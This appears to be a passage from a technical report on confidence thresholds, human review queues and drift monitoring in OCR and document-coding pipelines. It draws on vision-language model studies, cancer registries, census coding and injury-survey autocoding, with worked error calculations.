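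Classifiers of this kind, including some that used the model's attention to the image, averaged 82.5% on these problems. That doesn't mean they work better on damaged images, because abstaining is always right when a question asks about text that doesn't exist, and a classifier that always abstained would score 100% on such questions. The best signals came from the model's middle layers.

### Agreement across altered images

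*Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works with any model. The model reads the original image and four copies that are slightly shifted, cropped or resized. A correct reading should stay the same across all five images, while an invented one often changes.

1. Discard any reading that is too long for the space the text takes up.
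2. Require at least three remaining readings, with one more common than any other.
3. Require the most common reading to make up at least half of them. A stricter setting requires 90%.
4. Measure how many character edits separate each reading from the most common one, relative to length, and reject the text if the average exceeds 0.4.

The tests used two sets of short text crops from photographs, such as words on signs. On the larger set, coverage ranged from 89.0% to 96.2% across three models. An error counts as severe if the number of edits needed to correct it is at least twice the length of the correct text.

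| Model | Coverage | CER, all outputs | CER, accepted | Severe errors per 1,000, all | Severe errors per 1,000, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 89.5% | 110.5% | 8.4% | 33.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3 (4B) | 94.9% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 3.7 | 0.7 |

A threshold on LLaVA-Phi3's token probability, set to accept about as many outputs, left 19.6 severe errors per 1,000. The method is therefore very good at removing runaway text, but it lets many ordinary mistakes through. Only 76.7% of the words it accepted from LLaVA-Phi3 were exactly right. LLaVA-Phi3 read 70% of all the words correctly, so even a perfect confidence score could have raised that figure to only 78% at the same coverage. A business that needed an error rate of 5% among accepted words would have to accept fewer words or use a better model.

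Reading five versions took 4.5 times as long as reading one, and reading seven gave almost no benefit over reading five. Gong and colleagues suggest using the method only for uncertain or high-value text.

### Marking doubtful words

A third approach trains the model to bracket the parts of its transcription that are likely to be wrong. *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports an F1 of 0.685 for the brackets, with no loss of transcription accuracy. F1 here combines the share of bracketed words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that are bracketed.

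Paper Notes, a website of machine-written summaries, gives more detail about the method. The researchers first have the base model transcribe damaged pages, compare the result with the correct text and put brackets around the errors. The model learns from these examples, then practises with a reward that is roughly

reward = (1 − *e*) + 0.9 × *e* × *F*,

where *e* is the error rate and *F* measures the quality of the marking. With 10% of the text wrong and every error marked perfectly, the reward is 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99. With 20% wrong and perfectly marked, it is 0.98. The model therefore can't gain by making extra errors in order to mark them. Without any marks, 10% errors would earn 0.90.

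According to the same summary, the test pages were book text with artificial blur, noise and stains, and the model marked 62% of its errors. Combined with the F1 of 0.685, this means about 77% of the marked words were wrong. Word accuracy was 83.9%, so a page of 1,000 words would have about 161 errors. The model would mark about 130 words, 100 of them wrong, and leave 61 errors among the other 870, an error rate of 7% compared with 16% for the whole page. Reviewing only the marked words would remove most of the errors for little work, but would leave too many for payments.

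The marks are either present or absent, so a business can't raise a threshold to catch more errors. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) applies a similar approach to identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, which are closer to business use. It trains a model to refuse to answer when parts of a document are unreadable, and reports fewer invented values.

None of these methods has a separate published result for handwriting. The classifiers were trained and tested on scene text and mixed OCR collections, the altered-image method only on scene text, and the bracket method on blurred print.

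### The ambiguous digit under each signal

The table uses the earlier example of a VLM that read 7,250 as 1,250 and gave the first digit a probability of 0.86. In this hypothetical case, the model writes each digit as a separate token and gives each of the other three a probability of 0.99, and the threshold is 0.80. All the figures are invented except the agreement levels for altered images.

| Signal | Result for 1,250 | Accepted? |
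|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.86 | Yes |
| Length-normalised token probability | 0.96 | Yes |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.95, the model's usual answer | Yes |
| Self-consistency, five samples | At least four samples agree 85% of the time | Usually |
| Altered images, four of five giving 1,250 | 80% agreement | Yes at the 50% setting, no at 90% |
| Older recogniser | Returns 7,250, so the readings disagree | No |
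| Arithmetic | Line items add up to 7,250 | No |
| Hidden-state classifier | Depends on whether it has learned from similar errors | Unknown |
| Bracketing | Depends on whether the model marks the 1 | Unknown |

Edit-distance measures are little help with such an error. If one altered image gives 7,250 and four give 1,250, only one digit in four differs, and only in one image of five, so the average distance is 0.05, far below the limit of 0.4. The final error would have a CER of 25% and wouldn't count as severe, even though the amount is wrong by 6,000.

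In this example, the two signals that are certain to catch the error use evidence other than the VLM's reading. Neither will help if the form has no line items and the older recogniser also reads a 1.

### Handwritten forms with a review threshold

The largest practical example is the transcription of 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* (2021) describes how the project set its threshold. An older type of recogniser scored its confidence in each of a code's three digits, and an image went to a reviewer if any digit scored below 0.65. Errors fell fastest over the first 3% to 4% of images reviewed. After that, reviewers had to check more images for each further correction. At the chosen threshold, 68,000 images, or 2.93%, went to reviewers, with an estimated accuracy of 97%.

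At this threshold, a 7 with a score of 0.75 would pass. A three-digit code with each digit at 0.66 would also pass, although the chance of all three being right would be only 29% if the scores were calibrated and the errors independent. The rule suited a project where a small share of errors was acceptable, but a bank account number would need a stricter one.

*More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) reports that people reviewing the 90,000 codes with the lowest scores were unsure, or entered an invalid code, for 5.1% of the images. Reviewers agreed on 86% of the 9,000 images that several people checked independently. Some of the handwriting was therefore hard for people too, and their answers were not perfect labels for testing the score.

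The recogniser also favoured common occupation codes and misread rare ones more often. This is a weaker form of the VLM's problem, since the recogniser had learned which codes were common. It might make more errors on a batch from a region with different occupations, even if the handwriting were equally clear.

*Use of Metric Learning for the Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (2025) gives costs for a similar arrangement. Fewer than 3% of digits fell below the threshold, and checking them cost about $250 for 10,000 forms, compared with about $1,100 for having people enter every form. The saving is probably smaller than the 3% rate would lead one to expect, because each form holds many digits. If a form has ten digits, each with an independent 3% chance of a low score, 26% of forms will need review. The cost estimate also assumes that reviewers correct every digit they see.

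For VLMs, the evidence on handwriting is mostly about accuracy rather than confidence. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) tested thirteen systems on handwritten text and formulas and found that some corrected what the writer had written, as the Amazon researchers found with print. *CARLAR Influence* (2026) recorded the confidence that models stated on 243 cheques, but it counted a missing confidence as zero, so its averages partly reflect how often a model gave a number.

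### Unseen writers and scripts

Few studies have measured whether a confidence score stays calibrated from one person's handwriting to another's. The census project set a threshold for one collection and applied it to that same collection. A test of drift would set the threshold on some writers, apply it to others, and report the error rate among accepted outputs for each group. No such test of a current VLM appears to have been published.

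Standard datasets make this harder to study. *Beyond Recognition* (2026), which presents a recogniser for Arabic manuscripts, notes that several official test sets share manuscripts with the training data. A model can do well on these sets partly because it has already seen the same handwriting. The paper also states that the recogniser's confidence scores are not calibrated across the collection.

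In its results, one page with a decorative frame had a character error rate (CER) of 32.9% when software found the lines of text, but at most 3.6% when an expert marked them. The handwriting was readable, and the errors came from dividing the page incorrectly. If the software misses a line, the recogniser never receives it, so there are no character confidence scores to flag the error.

Unfamiliar scripts can also cause confident-looking errors. *GlotOCR Bench*, by Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, tested models on more than 100 scripts and found that most worked well on fewer than ten, and the best on fewer than thirty. On the others, the models returned either random noise or characters from a similar script they had learned. Those substituted characters could pass a check for valid text. The test images used computer fonts, so handwriting in these scripts is likely to be even harder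 to read.

To measure the effect of new writers, a business needs to divide its own labelled forms by writer, so that nobody's handwriting appears both in the data used to set the threshold and in the test data. Adding writers helps more than adding fields from the same writers, because someone who writes a 7 like a 1 will probably do so on every form.

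## Errors that remain after routing and review

Some wrong outputs pass the threshold, and reviewers fail to correct some of the others. Write *c* for coverage, *e* for the accepted error rate and *r* for the share of reviewed outputs that are still wrong after review. Then

total error = *c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

Suppose a pipeline extracts 10,000 fields a day with 90% accuracy. It accepts 80% of them without review, and 1% of those are wrong. Reviewers check the rest, where they miss 10% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct values.

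| | Accepted | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong before review | 80 | 920 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | | 92 |
| Correct values that reviewers spoil | | 11 |
| Wrong at the end | 80 | 103 |

The system ends the day with 183 wrong fields, or 1.8%. More than half come from the 20% of fields that reviewers checked. Halving the error rate among accepted fields would remove 40 errors, and halving the reviewers' miss rate would remove 46.

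The same figures show when review does harm. If a field has probability *p* of being wrong, reviewers miss a share *m* of errors and spoil a share *s* of correct values, the chance that it is wrong after review is *mp* + *s*(1 − *p*). That is lower than *p* only when

*p* > *s* / (1 − *m* + *s*).

Here the limit is 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. Reviewing fields with an error probability below this limit adds errors on average, even if the review costs nothing.

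### From fields to documents

If a document has 20 fields, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that it contains at least one mistake is 18.2% (1 − 0.99²⁰). At the table's error rate of 183 in 10,000, that chance is 31%. To keep mistakes to 1% of documents, a business would need a field error rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, it would need to check about 6,000 fields and find no errors.

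Coverage shrinks in the same way. If the pipeline accepts each field with 80% probability, independently of the others, only 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, of 20-field documents pass without any human review.

Errors usually cluster, because a bad scan or an unfamiliar layout affects several fields at once. Suppose 5% of documents are bad scans with a field error rate of 10%, and the rest have a rate of 0.53%, so the average is still 1%. About 88% of the bad scans and 10% of the others then contain a mistake, for a total of 13.9% of all documents instead of 18.2%. In the extreme case, where a document's fields are either all wrong or all right, only 1% of documents are affected. The receipts in the earlier test of prediction sets fell between these extremes.

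Because errors cluster, one error is also a sign that there may be others in the same document. In the mixed example, half of the wrong fields are on the 5% of documents with bad scans. A reviewer who finds a mistake on such a page should also check its accepted fields, but a field-by-field queue wouldn't prompt them to.

### Cancer registries

In an early test of this kind of routing in 2022, simple word-based classifiers labelled the clear cases among pathology reports from Stanford Hospital and left the doubtful ones to people. This cut manual reading by 57% to 95% across four questions about diagnosis and surgery. The reduction was smallest for the question of whether a patient had glioblastoma, a brain cancer. On the 57% of charts that the classifier labelled itself, it was right for 96% of patients with the disease and 96% of those without, so about 4% of its labels on these charts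 were wrong. The error rate was 2% for "yes" labels and 9% for "no" labels.

The three questions with larger savings concerned bowel cancer, and those results may be optimistic. The researchers split the 601 charts into training and test sets by chart rather than by patient. The charts came from 298 patients, so many patients probably had charts in both sets.

US cancer registries code pathology reports for the tumour's site, subsite, side of the body, histology (tissue type) and behaviour (such as malignant or benign). According to *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), the National Cancer Institute's registry programme requires a model to be at least 97% accurate before using it.

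In *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested whether a confidence threshold set for 97% accuracy would still give that accuracy in a new registry. They trained a small text classifier on reports from five registries, found the lowest threshold that gave that accuracy on held-out reports from those registries, and applied it to 441,732 reports from a sixth.

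| Item | Possible codes | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 70 | 90.6% | 3.9% |
| Subsite | 326 | 34.5% | 5.6% |
| Side of the body | 7 | 87.8% | 4.0% |
| Histology | 639 | 23.9% | 4.9% |
| Behaviour | 4 | 99.5% | 2.3% |

Four of the five items exceeded the 3% error target, and the rate for subsite was nearly twice the target. The researchers chose this registry because accuracy had dropped most on it in earlier work, so this is close to a worst case among the six. They then trained a second model on the averaged predictions of 1,000 copies of the first. For histology, the second model raised coverage to 27.2% and lowered the accepted error rate to 4.2%, still above the target.

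Some of these apparent errors come from wrong labels. De Angeli and colleagues inspected reports where all 1,000 models agreed on a code that contradicted the label, and found that the label was wrong in every one. The true accepted error rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table. Wrong labels don't easily explain the rise above 3%, though, because the reports used to set the threshold had the same kind of labelling errors.

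For subsite, the accepted errors make up 1.9% of all reports (34.5% × 5.6%). If people got 5% of the remaining reports wrong, they would add another 3.3%, for a total of 5.2%. Most of the errors would come from manual coding, even though the threshold had missed its target.

A report needs no manual coding only if the model doesn't abstain on any of the five items. With the coverage in the table, that would happen for 6.5% of reports if abstentions on the five items were independent, and for at most 23.9% if they coincided completely. The classifier in *Why I'm not Answering* (2020) abstained on the whole report whenever it abstained on one item, so its abstentions always coincided. Its designers aimed for at least 95% accuracy on each item and at most 50% abstention.

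The system now in use has reached about half that coverage. According to National Cancer Institute slides from about 2024, 19 registries run an abstaining model that codes 23% to 27% of reports with more than 98% accuracy "across all data elements", saving about 14,000 hours of work a year. The slides don't explain how errors were counted. At most 2% of the accepted reports contain a mistake if the accuracy figure means that all five codes are right, but up to 9.6% could if it applies to each code separately and errors are independent.

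### Discarding reports nobody will read

Registries also have to decide which reports concern a reportable cancer. In Kentucky, a classifier discards the reports it labels irrelevant, and a specialist reads the rest. The discarded reports are the outputs accepted without review, and the registry may miss a case if one is discarded by mistake.

The Kentucky registry first used a classifier trained in Seattle. It had been 98.6% accurate there, but it sent Kentucky's staff many irrelevant reports. Hands, Huang and colleagues trained a replacement on Kentucky reports and tested both classifiers on 418,166 other reports (*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, 2026).

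| | Seattle model | Kentucky model |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable reports missed | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Irrelevant reports sent to staff | 18.3% | 9.7% |

The Kentucky model would discard about 238,000 reports (57%), of which about 460 would be reportable, so its accepted error rate is about 0.2%. The miss rate of 0.3% is more useful because it is a share of the 154,580 reportable reports. Adding more irrelevant reports to the test would lower the accepted error rate without finding any more cancers.

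The true miss rate could be higher. The Seattle model had discarded about half the test reports without anyone reading them, and the researchers labelled all of these irrelevant. If the Seattle model had wrongly discarded a report and the Kentucky model did the same, the test counted the Kentucky model's decision as correct. The labels also favour the Seattle model, because they count all its decisions on that half as correct.

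### Censuses and surveys

*Automated text coding* (Office for National Statistics, 2023) describes how the 2021 census of England and Wales turned written answers into codes by matching them against lists of known terms, without a language model. For most questions, such as religion and ethnic group, the software accepted a match with a similarity score of at least 0.8, and expert coders handled the answers it couldn't code. The agency then checked a 1% sample of the finished records, so its quality figures cover the software's and the expert coders' work together.

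The last column below shows the highest error rate for automatically accepted codes that is consistent with the published figures, calculated as if every remaining error came from automatic coding.

| Question | Coded automatically | Wrong at the end | Highest possible accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | 94.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Occupation | 65.3% | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Industry | 52.7% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
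| Gender identity | 86.9% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 82.6% | 9.5% | 11.5% |

For ethnic group, the whole-system figure is enough to show that automatic coding worked. For sexual orientation, the error rate among automatically accepted answers could be anywhere from zero to 11.5%. If it was zero and people coded all the other answers, they got about 55% of those wrong. To improve the result, an agency would first need to know whether the errors came from automatic or human coding.

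AIML4OS, a European project on machine learning in official statistics, reports a system that automatically codes 13% of industry descriptions and 38% of occupations. Its text-matching threshold keeps the error rate below 3% to 4%, about the same as for manual coding.

Software that matches people's average error rate can still raise the total error rate. Suppose people get 4% of all occupations wrong, with error rates of 1% on the easiest 38% and 5.8% on the rest. If software takes over the easy ones with a 4% error rate, the total becomes 0.38 × 4% + 0.62 × 5.8%, or 5.1%. A fair comparison uses people's error rate on the outputs that the software accepts, which is usually lower than their average.

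The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the percentage of codes assigned automatically in a US survey of workplace injuries, but no error rates. In 2014, 26% of occupation codes and none of the other types were assigned automatically. By 2022, the share was between 83% and 95%, depending on the type of code. It fell to between 72% and 89% in 2023.

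Figures for coverage are much easier to find than audited figures for accepted errors. None of these agency documents reports a fresh, independent check of outputs that a live system accepted. In one research project, *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025), experts audited 242 automatically accepted text labels and counted those they overturned. Even with no errors in 242 items, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1.2%, so an audit of that size is too small to confirm a stricter target.

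### When the average hides a group

Routing can lower the total error rate while making the results worse for some people or suppliers. Suppose 90% of the fields on a business's invoices are in English and 10% are in Polish. Staff type in every field by hand and get 3% wrong in each language. The business then introduces a model and a confidence threshold, and reviewers still get 3% of their fields wrong.

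| | English | Polish | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Accepted error rate | 2% | 12% | 2.6% |
| Total error before routing | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Total error after routing | 2.2% | 7.5% | 2.7% |

The overall result improves, but the error rate on Polish invoices more than doubles. A manager who sees only the last column would call the change a success. The earlier test of a single threshold across languages found a real gap of this kind. On the harder of its two tasks, 29% of the accepted outputs in Urdu were wrong.

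The Kentucky registry shows the same pattern across diseases. Among reports linked to a known cancer case, the model missed 0.1% overall, but only 0.01% for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer, the two most common sites in the data. The highest miss rates were all for rare cancers, such as those of the tongue, mouth and gum. Hands and colleagues expected this because the model had few examples of those cancers to learn from. The model missed no reports for 45 cancer sites, though this may be due to chance for sites with few reports.

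Reports not linked to a case had a miss rate of 0.7%, seven times the rate for linked reports. A registry that tracked only the overall rate of 0.3% would overlook both differences, and a study of mouth cancer based on its records would miss more patients than that rate implies.

Who filled in a form can affect accuracy as much as the form's subject does. In the AIML4OS tests, the model's top five predictions included the correct occupation code for 95% of job titles in an earnings survey, which professional staff complete, but for only 76% in the labour force survey, where members of the public describe their own jobs. These figures measure accuracy before routing, and a good confidence score could still send the harder titles to reviewers. Even so, a business that added a channel for private customers alongside its corporate one would be wise to measure errors in accepted outputs separately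 for each.

### Letting the model choose what people check

When reviewers have a fixed amount of time, the pipeline can give them a check set, which contains the outputs that most need human judgement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) tested whether language models can choose that set. Four models sorted tweets about disasters, and people could check 20% of the results.

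The researchers compared two ways of choosing which classifications to send to the reviewer. In the first, the model rated its confidence in each classification separately, and the lowest-rated fifth went to the reviewer. In the second, the model received a whole list of tweets with their classifications and had to pick the ones most likely to be wrong. The table gives the accuracy after review, averaged over six disasters, at deciding whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid. The column for random checks is calculated from the accuracy before review.

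| Model | Before review | Random 20% checked | Lowest separate ratings | Picked from lists of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 86% | 90% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 79% | 87% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 75% | 77% | 75% |

Checking 20% of the outputs can raise accuracy by at most 20 points, which would happen only if every checked output was wrong. GPT-4o gained 13 points with separate ratings, so its outputs were wrong for about 65% of the tweets sent to the reviewer, compared with 26% of all tweets. For the two small models, the selection was little better than picking outputs at random.

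dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that separate ratings are more reliable. The results for GPT-4o are closer than that suggests. On this task, picking from a list did as well or better for all six disasters. On a second task, sorting tweets by the kind of aid information they contained, separate ratings did as well or better than lists of 100 for all ten disasters.

A stronger argument against the lists is that shuffling 100 tweets changed which ones the model picked. Over the two tasks, the agreement between GPT-4o's choices ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 depending on the disaster, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models also returned the wrong number of tweets or altered the identifiers. The researchers therefore shuffled each list ten times and took a majority vote. They estimate that Llama needs 18.4 seconds to rate 100 tweets separately and 3 seconds to pick from the list. If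 the 3 seconds cover a single prompt, ten prompts would take 30 seconds, which is longer than rating the tweets separately.

All these results assume that the reviewer corrects every misclassified tweet in the check set. If reviewers got 10% of the set wrong, each figure after review would fall by two points. The assumption is least safe for the tweets chosen for review. The researchers looked at some of them and found that many contained several kinds of information and fitted more than one category, which makes them hard for people to classify too.

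### How accurate the reviewers are

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured its coders and its software on the same cases. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, had panels of experts recode 1,000 injury descriptions without seeing the original codes, and national experts settled the disagreements. The manual process in the table consisted of a trained coder, automatic consistency checks, and state and national reviews.

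| Code | Wrong, manual process | Wrong, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 31.7% | 21.4% |
| Nature of injury | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Part of body | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Event | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Source of injury | 37.2% | 24.2% |
| Secondary source | 20.6% | 15.0% |

The software made fewer errors than people on every code. Sending doubtful cases to people can still help, but only if they do better than the software on those cases. Accepting everything gives an error rate of 30.2%. Suppose the network instead accepts half the event codes and gets 10% of them wrong. The software would then be wrong on about 50% of the other half. If people reviewed that half and got their usual 47.6% wrong, the total error rate would fall only to 28.8%. If the doubtful cases were harder for people too, and they got 60% wrong, the total would rise to 35%.

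The agency takes this into account when it chooses a threshold. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure explains that for every threshold, the analyst uses the software's codes above it and the human codes below it, then compares the mixture with the experts' codes. The best threshold gives the most accurate mixture. A business can do the same if, for a sample of outputs, it has both the answers its reviewers gave in their normal work and the correct answers.

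Even experts often disagree. In Measure's panel, pairs of experts agreed on 70.4% of codes on average. One cause is ambiguity, as in the job title "firefighter/paramedic", which names two jobs with different codes. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites agreement between 42% and 71% for manual occupation coding.

Disagreement among reviewers also distorts measurements of the model. If each expert is independently right with the same probability, and two wrong experts rarely choose the same code, 70.4% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² is about 0.70. A perfect model checked against one such expert would appear to have an error rate of about 16%. The same problem affects *Feasibility and Reliability of Automated Coding of Occupation*, which compared a US government tool that coded 60% to 72% of survey answers with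 one professional coder. On detailed codes, their agreement beyond chance was just under 70%, but we can't tell from that figure which of them was wrong when they disagreed.

Kentucky's audit gives an idea of how many errors hurried review can leave. A single specialist had quickly labelled most of the reports. Two others then read a sample of 600 in full without seeing the first labels, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 600, 300 had been labelled reportable, but the careful review found only about 239 that were. At least 61 of the 300, or 20%, therefore had the wrong label under the stricter reading. Part of the gap comes from the first specialist's instructions to keep anything that might be a cancer case.

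### Seeing the model's answer

Reviewers usually see the extracted value filled in, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion with too little scrutiny. In the example at the start of this section, if pre-filled values raised the reviewers' miss rate from 10% to 30%, the day's errors would double from 183 to 367, with no change in the model or the threshold.

People may also react in the opposite way. Kaplan (2021), in *Note to Reviewer*, sets out an experiment for the injury survey and points to research in both directions. Some suggests that people take the first acceptable answer to save effort, and some that they distrust software even when it outperforms them. The document describes only the design, which separates several effects that a business would also want to distinguish:

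- Some participants see the suggested codes before choosing their own, and others see them afterwards and can change their answer.
- A third see the probability of each suggestion, a third see only the ranking, and a third see neither.
- Some read that the software is highly accurate, and others that it may make mistakes.
- In half of the cases, the software gives its highest probability or rank to a code that looks wrong.

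The last condition matters most after drift, when a misleading score is more likely. The participants were to be online workers, each coding 24 invented cases, because the agency had too few real coders for an experiment. Even a clear result might not apply to trained staff.

A list of suggestions can also leave out the right answer. When the AIML4OS model suggests five codes for a job title in the labour force survey, the correct one is missing in 24% of cases, and a coder would have to notice that before searching for it.

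Highlighting a value's source on the page should save reviewers time, but only if the highlight is in the right place. Even after fine-tuning, about 41% of VERDICT's boxes were wrong on shareholding notices it had not seen in training. If the box surrounds the wrong date and the pre-filled value matches it, a reviewer who looks only inside the box will confirm the error.

Drift can strain reviewers at the same time. If coverage falls from 80% to 70%, the review queue grows by half, and the same staff have a third less time for each field. On VERDICT's other new form type, about 85% of the fields sent to review at a threshold of 0.90 were already correct. Reviewers who confirm most of the values they see may begin to confirm wrong ones too.

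A business can estimate its reviewers' miss rate by planting known errors in the queue. If they miss 30 of 200 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 21%. Repeating the test with the score hidden, the highlight removed or a longer queue would show whether any of these affects the miss rate. The planted values should resemble the model's real mistakes, such as a print date in place of an issue date, because reviewers will easily spot a random string.

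## Detecting drift and resetting the threshold

Reviewers see only the outputs that the pipeline rejects. If a supplier redesigns its invoice and the pipeline starts accepting wrong totals, none of those totals reach the review queue. To learn how often accepted outputs are wrong, the business has to check a random sample of them.

### A weekly audit

Suppose someone checks 300 accepted fields each week, drawn at random from 300 different documents. They should find about three errors if 1% of accepted fields are wrong, and about nine if 3% are. If the business raises an alarm at seven errors, the chances of an alarm are as follows.

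| True accepted error rate | Expected errors | Chance of an alarm in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3% |
| 2% | 6 | 39% |
| 3% | 9 | 80% |
| 5% | 15 | 99% |

While the error rate stays at 1%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 30 weeks. If the rate rises to 3%, the chance of missing the rise two weeks in a row is only about 4%. Lowering the alarm level to six errors catches that rise in 89% of weeks but increases false alarms to 8% of weeks.

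The pipeline in the previous section sends 2,000 fields a day to reviewers, and the audit adds about 3% to their weekly work. The audited fields should be mixed into the normal queue unmarked, so that reviewers check them the same way as the rest. A second person should confirm each error found, because an auditor who wrongly flags 1% of correct values would make a true error rate of 1% look like about 2%.

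### Sampling new layouts more heavily

A plain random sample contains few fields from new layouts. If 400 of the week's 8,000 accepted fields come from new layouts, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them. The business could instead audit 150 fields from new layouts and 150 from familiar ones.

Suppose the audit finds 15 errors among the new layouts and two among the familiar ones. The raw rate, 17 in 300 or 5.7%, is far too high for the whole stream, because the sample contains too many new layouts. The correction divides each error by the field's chance *p* of being in the sample:

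accepted error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*p*, summed over the wrong fields in the audit.

Here *N* is 8,000. A field from a new layout had a 150/400 chance of selection, so each error counts for 2.7 fields. A field from a familiar layout had a 150/7,600 chance, so each error counts for 50.7. The estimate is (15 × 2.7 + 2 × 50.7) / 8,000, or about 1.8%. This correction is known as inverse probability weighting or the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) uses it to adjust a threshold when some outcomes are missing.

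The overall estimate is slightly less precise than one from a plain sample, with a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 0.8. But the business learns that about 10% of accepted fields from new layouts are wrong, which a plain sample with only one or two such errors could not have established. The seven-error alarm doesn't apply to the weighted sample, so each group needs its own limit.

### Carrying evidence from week to week

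The weekly alarm doesn't use data from earlier weeks, so it can miss a small, lasting rise in the error rate. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) accumulates evidence using a method called testing by betting, and runs a separate test for every candidate threshold. In a simple version, an imaginary stake starts at 1. Each audited error multiplies it by 3, and each correct field multiplies it by about 0.98. If the true error rate is 1% or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the audit continues. A week with nine errors in 300 audited fields multiplies the stake by about 52, which is enough for an alarm.

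But a week with three errors shrinks the stake to about 0.06, so after a long quiet period it needs many bad weeks to recover. The alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness, because it depends on the average error rate since monitoring began. After 50 weeks at 1%, the error rate would have to stay at 3% for another 50 weeks before that average passed 2%. Restarting the test every quarter avoids this, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

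The main contribution of Zhang and colleagues is a way to get more out of a few labels. A second model judges a large number of outputs, and the audit corrects its bias. Suppose the second model calls 2.5% of all accepted fields wrong. On the 300 audited fields it calls 2.7% wrong, while people find 1.0%. The corrected estimate is

2.5% + (1.0% − 2.7%) = 0.8%.

If the audited fields are a random sample, the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the second model is. It is more precise than the audit alone only if the model's verdicts tend to match people's. A major machine-learning conference accepted the paper on this method, which reports tests on image classification, language-model monitoring and telecommunications, but none on documents.

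### Signals that need no labels

An audit takes days, whereas software can compute other signals as soon as documents arrive.

| Signal | Drift it can reveal | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Falling coverage | Documents that lower the scores | Wrong values whose scores stay high |
| Changed score distribution | Score changes that leave coverage the same | Wrong values whose scores stay high |
| Changed mix of predicted labels | More documents of a familiar type | A new layout that leaves the mix unchanged |
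| Distance from known layouts | New templates | A known template with a new meaning for a field |
| Falling OCR quality | Poor scans | Clean pages in a new layout |
| Disagreement between models | Misreadings by one model | Errors that both models make |

The size of a change in these signals is a poor guide to how much harm the drift causes. In the VERDICT test at a threshold of 0.90, coverage fell much further on the registration forms than on the shareholding notices, but the notices had a far higher accepted error rate. If the notices made up 4% of the stream, total coverage would have dropped by less than half a percentage point. Coverage is therefore worth tracking separately for each supplier or layout.

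*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on small language models that choose from a list of options. One detector counts the labels the model predicted in its last 50 decisions and uses a chi-squared test to compare them with the usual proportions. It caught 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of classes. Detectors based on confidence or on distance from familiar inputs missed these changes.

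The same test is easy to run on incoming mail. Suppose 10% of documents are normally credit notes, so 50 documents should include five, but the latest 50 include 15. The statistic is (15 − 5)²/5 + (35 − 45)²/45, or 22.2, far above the usual 5% cut-off of 3.84. A business that runs the test continuously needs a higher cut-off. Saeed and colleagues set theirs by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without drift raised an alarm. With six independent detectors, each at a 5% false-alarm rate, about a quarter of streams without drift would raise at least one alarm.

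A business can use a document's distance from known layouts to detect that it is new, but not to determine whether the output is wrong. Saeed and colleagues kept distance out of their confidence score because unfamiliar inputs often led to errors under some shifts but were easy under others. Liang and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would let through errors on familiar ones, and that real detectors also reject some familiar inputs that the model gets right. Rejecting every unfamiliar input can also be wasteful, since Gemini read both of VERDICT's new forms more accurately than the familiar documents.

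Training a classifier to predict difficulty from the input has a related weakness. According to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), such classifiers learn which kinds of question are easy in the training data, and that knowledge doesn't transfer to other kinds. The model's average log-probability matched or beat the classifiers on familiar questions and did much better when the questions changed.

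Confident errors are the most dangerous gap in drift detection because they don't change coverage or the score distribution. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested Apple's on-device language model. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and ranked answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47. About 68% of its answers to factual questions were both confident and wrong. If its accuracy fell further on new material, a histogram of its scores would hardly change.

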